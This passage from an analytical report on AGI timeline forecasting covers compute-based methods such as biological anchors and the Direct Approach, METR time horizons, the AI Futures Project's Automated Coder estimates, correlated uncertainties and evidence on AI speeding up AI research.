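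These systems also go beyond scaled pretraining, combining much better base models with reinforcement learning, long reasoning, software that checks proofs and, for Navier–Stokes, thousands of agents. LeCun can therefore say that nobody reached these results by "just" scaling up language models. This defends his claim but makes it much less useful as a forecast, because the same companies added all these parts within about two years and the systems are still built on a network that predicts text. Most of this counts as scaling up current approaches under the AAAI survey's broader wording.

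### How an objection changes a forecast

A forecaster can treat a missing ability as a chance that this approach never reaches AGI, or as a delay until someone finds the missing method. One formula covers both. Suppose F(t) is the chance that scaling would produce AGI within t years if nothing were missing, and p is the probability that something is. If nothing is missing, the chance of AGI by then is F(t). If something is, developers need the method as well as the scale. With a constant rate of discovery h, the chance of finding it within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), and the average wait is 1/h years. Combining the two cases gives

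chance of AGI within t years = F(t) × (1 − p × e^(−ht))

If h is zero, nobody ever finds the method, and the chance never exceeds 1 − p. The table uses invented values for F(t) and sets p at 60%.

| Years from now | Nothing missing | Average wait of 2 years | Average wait of 10 years | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 62% | 32% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 83% | 36% |

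The last column suits the question of whether this approach will ever produce AGI, but it is a poor way to forecast AGI itself, because the researchers who make these objections think the missing methods exist. Sutskever sees humans as proof that better learning is possible, and LeCun and Sutton are trying to build their alternatives. It is better to treat their objections as delays, so a long-range forecast depends more on h than on p.

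h is very hard to estimate. Trends in compute don't help much, because discoveries can take little compute. Sutskever recalls that the researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 used at most 64 chips in any experiment, equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objects that other researchers adopted the transformer only as experiments at larger and larger scales showed that it worked, so a company without much compute might have the right idea without recognising it.

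Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that companies already have plenty of proposals for new methods but won't risk pursuing them while language models keep improving. On this view, if scaling stopped working, there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals, and then progress would continue from where it left off. Extrapolating from current models could then give the right date for AGI even if those models can't reach it.

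This assumes one of the proposals works. No alternative has yet matched language models across a wide range of tasks, though none has had a comparable budget. The same reasoning could also imply a longer delay. The table assumes the search is already under way, but companies may wait until scaling fails before they start. If the average wait is ten years and the search begins in year five, the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 62% to 51%.

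## How do forecasters turn these trends into a date?

The best-known forecasts from 2020 to 2024 mostly dated AGI by estimating how much compute it needs and when somebody could pay for that much. More recent ones measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend until it reaches a chosen level of ability.

### Estimating the compute from biology

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a 2020 draft for the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It uses brains and evolution as reference points to guess how much training such a system needs.

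Cotra estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, give or take a factor of 100, and assumed that a transformative model would use ten times that. A person has lived for 10⁹ seconds by the age of about 30, so on this estimate their brain has performed 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the lowest anchor. The highest anchor is the total computation of all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

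Most of the weight goes to estimates in between, which treat the model as an ordinary neural network the size of a brain:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example measure how much experience the model needs before its performance can be scored. Suppose it needs 10¹⁴ examples and runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If each is a project whose result appears after 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, training takes 10³⁶ FLOP. Text prediction uses short examples because each prediction can be checked immediately against the next token. Cotra gave short examples a weight of about 20% and longer ones 45%, so doubt about whether unsupervised pretraining is enough added several orders of magnitude to the estimate.

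The other half of the calculation is what a developer can afford in a given year:

affordable compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain since 2020

Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that methods would become twice as efficient every two to three years. For 2050, this gives very roughly $500 billion × 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is equivalent to 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050 is the share of estimates of the required compute that fall below this number, or about half. Repeating the calculation for every year gave a median of around 2050.

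Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and engineered systems use computation so differently that the brain puts no useful limit on what an engineered system would need. Cotra partly concedes this in the report by spreading her estimates over 17 orders of magnitude. But with a range that wide, the median depends mostly on how the estimates are weighted, and she chose the weights by judgement.

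### Estimating the compute from text prediction

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's "Direct Approach", which Epoch AI published in 2023, bases its estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model could do a scientist's work if it could write a scientific paper that nobody could tell from a real one. The method therefore estimates how much training a model needs to write text of that length that is indistinguishable from human text.

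Imagine a perfect judge who reads a text one token at a time and starts with even odds on whether a human or the model wrote it. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the probability a human would have written it, p, divided by the probability the model gave it, q. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by

log p − log q

If a human did write the text, the average of −log q is the model's pretraining loss, L, and the average of −log p is the irreducible loss, E. Each token therefore adds L − E on average, which is exactly the reducible loss. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2.2, so the number of tokens needed is about

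k = 2.2 / (L − E)

Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25, so a perfect judge could distinguish its text from a person's after nine tokens. Human judges need much more text, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k, the number of tokens a perfect judge needs, by a factor to account for this. If that factor is 50 and the paper has 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss must fall to 0.011, less than a twentieth of Chinchilla's. That takes about 3 × 10³² FLOP with the published Chinchilla constants, but 2 × 10³⁰ with the later refit. Fivefold annual growth would provide close to that much compute in mid-2030.

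The result is very sensitive to the length of the text. Producing a paper ten times longer requires a tenth of the reducible loss, and so between 400,000 and 3 million times the compute.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because a model could do useful science while writing in an obviously artificial style. To produce text indistinguishable from a person's, it must reproduce people's phrasing and mistakes as well as their reasoning. Developers may also find a method that takes less compute than imitation. OpenAI did so soon afterwards, raising its models' scores from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss.

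The bound holds only on average, for text like the training data, so a model could pass the test on typical papers and still fail when asked for an unusual one. It also assumes that a paper contains enough evidence of the work behind it, although papers rarely report failed experiments. An interactive version of the method combines the compute estimate with projections of spending, chips and efficiency. With its original settings, the median date for transformative AI was in the early 2030s.

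### Counting orders of magnitude

In the 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the next few years with the last few instead of estimating what AGI needs. He estimated that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and better methods added another one or two. He described the models as going from preschooler to smart high-schooler over those four years.

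Aschenbrenner expected compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. He estimated that between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, compute would add two to three orders of magnitude and efficiency one to three, with a best guess of about five in total. He also counted "unhobbling", changes such as reasoning and tool use that let a model apply abilities it already has. He concluded that a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 made it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027.

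The method's great strength is that its inputs are easy to check. But its conclusion depends on the next five orders of magnitude of compute adding as much ability as the previous five did, which a scaling law doesn't guarantee. If each tenfold increase removes 30% of the reducible loss, the first five reduce it from 1.00 to 0.17 and the next five from 0.17 to 0.03. Whether that smaller improvement adds as much ability depends on what the remaining errors are. Comparing models to people at different stages of schooling doesn't settle this, because nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a high-schooler from a researcher.

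### Adding AI's effect on AI research

The methods so far assume that AI does not contribute to its own progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, "What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds", simulates an economy in which AI gradually takes over research. It defines AGI as AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and estimates how long it would take to get there from AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

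Davidson took the compute requirement from biological anchors, with a best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods. He added an estimate of the gap between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate 100%. His best guess was four orders of magnitude of effective compute, which would take four years to cross if effective compute grew tenfold a year. In his simulation, growing investment and automated research shorten that time. He gave about a 50% chance that the crossing takes less than three years and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten.

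Whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation depends mainly on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each takes 79% as long as the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer and progress slows. A forecaster who agrees with Davidson about everything else can therefore reach the opposite conclusion by choosing a value of r on the other side of 1.

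### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced a measure of ability that forecasters could extrapolate directly. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes with 50% reliability.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

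chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, σ is the logistic function and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 0.6, the chance rises to 80% for tasks a fifth as long.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work by itself. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because its testers start with no knowledge of the project. Someone who knows the code may do a "two-hour" task in much less time.

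*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Recent growth has been faster, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters lowered their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

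The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, even that factor shifts a forecast by only about five months. A bias that grew with task length would matter more, because it could make the doubling time itself wrong. This could happen if METR's testers on the hardest tasks were also its strongest, but outsiders don't have the data to check.

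Equal multiples of task length are also not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models moved through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up people saw then may have come from the tasks. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because models are now well past 30 minutes.

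### Why horizons are becoming hard to measure

A test can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates were already uncertain for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because there are few very long tasks, and METR often has to guess how long a person would need for them. Depending on where the true figure lies in that interval, horizons had doubled every five weeks to every five months since GPT-5 came out six months earlier.

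In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of evidence Anthropic had shared, and thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

METR returned to the problem in its November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are increasingly difficult to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found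 none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks solve only part of the problem, because people have to grade the open-ended ones, which is slow and expensive and leaves room for disagreement. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its programming, a forecast based on METR's time horizon for programming tasks will give too early a date for AI that can do a researcher's whole job.

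Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of growth. METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so the gap alone doesn't refute the trend. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This is a bigger problem for forecasters, because slower growth delays the forecast date more the further away it is, whereas a lower starting point delays it by a fixed amount.

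### From measured ability to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. It simulates the growth of compute, research staff and methods, with research speeding up as AI takes over more of it. The milestones are the Automated Coder, then a Superhuman AI Researcher, then AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is how the group defines AGI. The original version dated the first milestone using an estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

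In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the required time horizon was one year at 80% reliability, down from three years, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months and gives a date of May 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 25 months and the date is May 2028. On that assumption the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so requiring a hundred years instead of one makes little difference to the date.

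In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this one of the "huge weaknesses" of their earlier method. Another is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they therefore added two other ways to place the milestone. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

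The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values are an uplift of 2 now, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. The date depends more on today's uplift than on the target. Raising the target to 32 adds less than four months, while lowering today's uplift to 1.2, a value that an earlier METR study could support, moves the date to May 2029.

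Evidence on the current uplift is poor. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in April, while METR's study had measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue all lead to similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the thresholds and fed the results into the same model.

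### The revision of November 2026

In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly estimated how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

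Their own model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers and no AI. Its median date in those futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

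All of the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive during 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028. As before, they assume nobody deliberately slows development.

A single report therefore had a very large effect, and outsiders can't check most of it. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Filtering is also a doubtful way to fix a model whose forecast was badly wrong. It finds the settings under which the model would have been right, but the equations themselves may be wrong, in which case the futures it keeps are no better than those it discards. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

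In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treats the METR report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A roughly twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra AI labour from the start, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

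### Where each method puts the uncertainty

The table gives each method's own milestone, so its dates are not forecasts of the same event.

| Method | Milestone and central result | Main uncertainty | Role of unsupervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Transformative AI, about 2050 (2040 after revision) | Compute needed, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | The cheapest of several ways to train a brain-sized network |
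| Direct Approach | Transformative AI, early 2030s | Length of text that must pass as human, and how good the judges are | Supplies all the ability |
| Counting orders of magnitude | AI that does an AI researcher's job, 2027 | Whether the next five orders of magnitude bring as much as the last five | Supplies most of the ability, which other changes then release |
| Davidson's 2023 model | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about 3 years | The compute gap between the two, and how fast research gets harder | None of its own; any training that uses effective compute counts |
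| AI Futures model | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | How much AI already speeds up research, and how much further it must go | Hidden inside effective compute |

Pretraining has no separate role in methods that measure ability instead of predicting compute. Evidence that pretraining had failed would invalidate the Direct Approach's forecast, but it would affect the AI Futures model only indirectly, through slower growth in horizons or uplift.

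### How the older forecasts have fared

Cotra's projection of compute was very close. A $1 billion training run at the 2025 price would have used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. Her projection of progress in methods was much too low. Doubling every 2.5 years gives a fivefold gain between 2020 and 2026, whereas doubling every 8.4 months, the rate Ho and colleagues measured, would give a gain of about 380-fold.

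If efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year and Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, affordable compute nearly reaches the level Cotra projected for 2050 by 2035. This calculation ignores Cotra's cap on the total gain from methods. The compute requirement is also untested, because nobody has yet trained the system it describes.

In 2022, Cotra revised the median to about 2040 and raised the probability by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. Several of the reasons concerned the model's structure. Cotra now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the transformation, so the forecast required less capable AI. Training on short examples also looked more promising than in 2020, so Cotra gave more weight to the kind of learning that text prediction provides.

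Cotra has since underestimated progress again, this time over a much shorter period. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Within two months the best estimate had risen from five hours to twelve, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

Compute for OpenAI's largest models has grown at about the rate Aschenbrenner projected. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-6 Astra reportedly used nearly 10²⁷, an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude in three and a half years. Anthropic reached the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so Aschenbrenner may have overestimated how much progress comes from compute and underestimated how much comes from better methods. These errors would partly cancel in his total, and his argument depends only on the total. It is not yet clear whether his forecast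 of 2027 is right.

The AI Futures Project's authors have the best-documented record, because they grade themselves. Their 2025 scenario, AI 2027, described AI taking over coding and then research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. A July update raised this to 75%, and by August the group's range was 70% to 90%. Meanwhile their medians for the Automated Coder kept moving earlier:

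| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

So the scenario overestimated the pace of progress, and the model that replaced it underestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also still disagree widely, although they work together and use the same model. In August, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

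Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low. Sarma and colleagues note that surveyed researchers brought their forecasts forward between 2022 and 2023, with the median date moving 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour.

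Todd's 18 months are weak grounds for moving every forecast earlier. They fall entirely within the period after reasoning models appeared, when progress was unusually fast. Many of the predictions with clear answers also concern benchmarks, which suit current training methods. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters' records on next year's test scores are the best available evidence about who understands the trends, but they provide very little evidence about how much ability AGI requires.

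## How do the uncertainties depend on one another?

A forecast of AGI combines several uncertainties: how fast compute grows, how fast methods improve, how much effective compute AGI needs, and whether the current approach can reach AGI. Multiplying the chances of a good outcome for each works only if they are independent, so that learning one would not change your estimates of the others.

Suppose that by 2030 compute and algorithmic efficiency will each add either one or three orders of magnitude to effective compute, with equal chances. If they are independent, the total gain has a 25% chance of being two orders of magnitude, a 50% chance of being four and a 25% chance of being six. The chance of gaining at least five is therefore 25%, and the chance of gaining at least three is 75%. If the two always add the same amount, the total is either two or six, so both chances are 50%.

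The table also includes the opposite extreme, in which one input does well exactly when the other does badly. The last two rows also assume an 80% chance, independent of everything else, that the approach can reach AGI at all.

| | Independent | Always together | Always opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of at least 5 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Gain of at least 3 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| At least 5, and the approach works | 20% | 40% | 0% |
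| At least 3, and the approach works | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Every column has the same separate estimates and the same average gain of four orders of magnitude. Inputs that move together make extreme totals more likely, which raises the chance of reaching AGI if it needs more than the average gain and lowers that chance if it needs less. Real inputs are somewhere in between. If their correlation is ρ, the chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude is (1 + ρ)/4 and the chance of gaining at least three is (3 − ρ)/4.

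The 80% chance that the approach works may not be independent either. If the approach can't reach AGI, progress will probably disappoint people before 2030, and investors will spend less. In the extreme case, compute and methods grow slowly in every future where the approach fails. If the inputs also move together, the chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude with an approach that works is then 50%. A forecaster who multiplied the probabilities would get 20%.

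### Returns and investment

Investors pay for more compute when they expect AI to do more valuable work, so growth in compute depends partly on how well earlier spending turned out. *GATE* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, includes this link in an economic model. In the model, spending on chips and on research into chips and software increases effective compute. AI can then do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, which raises output. Some of the extra output pays for the next round of spending.

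The equation for research on software is

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ

- S is the efficiency of software so far.
- I is spending on software research, and λ sets how much extra spending helps.
- φ sets how much harder further gains become as software improves.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The model uses an equation of the same form for research on chips. When AI looks more profitable in the model, the number of chips, their efficiency and the efficiency of software can therefore increase at the same time. A forecaster who treated these increases as independent would underestimate the chance of getting all three.

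In the basic version of GATE, the investor knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate every task. An optional setting makes the investor uncertain by including several possible curves from compute to automation. The curves are identical at first, but some level off before AI can do everything. In an example from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the investor sees a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. The investor can't tell which curve is right while automation is below 30%. Once automation passes 30%, the investor rules out the pessimistic curve and has a reason to spend more, so one observation changes the outlook for automation, compute and methods together.

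The amounts of money in GATE are much less believable than the links between them. With its default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The initial share falls from 24% to about 15% if investors have doubts and companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. Even the lower figure is far above what companies actually invest. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons, including fear of future taxes and regulation, but can't say which matters most.

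GATE also covers only the favorable side of this dependence. It assumes that AI will eventually automate everything, so the investor's doubts always prove wrong. Real investors might instead find that automation has stopped at 30%. They would then cut spending, which would also slow research on chips and software.

Many analysts expect AI spending to slow soon. 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects AI investment to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and to be almost flat by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects growth in data-centre investment at the four largest cloud companies to fall from about 60% in 2027 to 12% in 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* (2026).

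Morgan Stanley expects shortages of chips, land, power and workers, rather than poor returns, to hold companies back. It estimates that a cloud company earns about 31% a year on chips it rents out, and says companies have already built many data centres ahead of demand. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports Gartner's more pessimistic prediction that spending on AI data centres will far exceed the revenue they bring in. A slowdown caused by poor returns would be evidence that AGI is further away than people thought, but we would learn very little about what AGI needs from one caused by a shortage of transformers for power stations.

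### More compute makes data scarcer

Data limits create dependence in the opposite direction, because text runs out sooner if compute grows faster. By the Chinchilla formula with its published constants, if a company has no new text, each further order of magnitude of compute is worth less than the last, whereas the worked example gave them all the same value. One extra order of magnitude is then worth about 0.8 of one with enough new text, and three are worth about 1.5.

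With this correction, the best outcome in the example is a gain of 4.5 orders of magnitude, with 1.5 from compute and 3 from methods. The chance of gaining at least five therefore falls to zero, even if compute and methods always move together. This is an extreme case, since developers can find some new text, repeat old text and generate more. But a forecaster who estimates the gain from compute and then subtracts a fixed penalty for data will be too pessimistic about slow growth and too optimistic about fast growth. GATE leaves data out entirely and says that this may make automation arrive too early in its model.

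### When methods depend on compute

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a slowdown in compute can also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would mean for METR's time horizons. They start from two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

- C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is any smooth function that turns it into a time horizon.
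- E is the compute that researchers use for experiments.
- λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder it becomes to improve methods that are already good.

Suppose E grows at a steady rate. If methods improve too slowly to keep up, E^λ / A^β rises and progress speeds up. If they improve too fast, it falls and progress slows down. Progress settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

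growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total. Effective compute then grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as compute.

The last step uses history. From 2019 to 2025 time horizons doubled about every seven months, while research compute also grew at a roughly steady rate. This would happen if a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthened the horizon by the same percentage, γ. So

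growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, because everything that multiplies the latter is constant. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, it takes two years to grow as much as it used to in one, so a seven-month doubling time for horizons becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant γ with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family have similar training methods but different amounts of compute, so when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, each family should form a straight line, with the same slope for both. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient split of compute. They do not consider the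 test decisive. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off slightly in the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the trend suggests.

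The delay is longer at 80% because models reach any given horizon later at that reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. If a milestone is T years away on the old trend, and growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate after s years, then

delay = (T − s) × (1/f − 1)

If the slowdown comes after three years and cuts the rate to a third, a milestone that was four years away arrives two years late, and one that was six years away arrives six years late. The delay would be longer if effective compute brings diminishing returns, and there were hints of this in the largest models tested. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

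### The assumptions after a year

The assumption of steady growth already looked doubtful when the paper appeared. Epoch AI found that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, which would be about 1.65 times the growth rate implied by a seven-month doubling time. For the proportional rule to hold, compute growth would have to rise from fourfold to almost tenfold a year, but the published figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are lower. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning gave companies a better way to use compute to extend the tasks AI systems can complete. The model can represent this only as a steady improvement in methods.

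Training and experiments may not have kept constant shares of compute either. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, while the company's total compute was growing quickly. If training runs stopped growing and experiments did not, horizons would grow only about half as fast as before (0.95/1.95), using Whitfill and colleagues' value of about 0.95 for λ/β. Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up. Its largest runs may well have grown, but the apparent speedup is easier to explain if methods can improve faster than the formula allows.

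The most important assumption is that experiments are always the bottleneck, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves AI methods ever faster without more chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, and halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human staff grows slowly, at 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, and AI labour could grow much faster.

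By the same formula, if annual compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold, effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep horizons on trend. A one-time fourfold increase in that labour would make up for only about one year of the slowdown. This calculation assumes that labour can keep replacing experiments indefinitely, which is optimistic about how much AI could contribute.

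METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether AI labour matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which contradicts the assumption that only experiments matter.

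Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high because AI labour and research compute grow together. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour, progress speeds up by 46% (2^0.55). But researchers who work twice as fast have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to double its research compute too. If it does, the rate of progress doubles. Labour accounts for 55% of this combined speed-up in logarithmic terms. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI itself is responsible for less than half.

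METR and Tadepalli may both be right, since training compute is only part of research compute. For a forecaster, how credit is divided between AI and compute matters less than the fact that the company bought the extra compute because AI made it more useful. But a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires dividing the credit. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the cause must plausibly be AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

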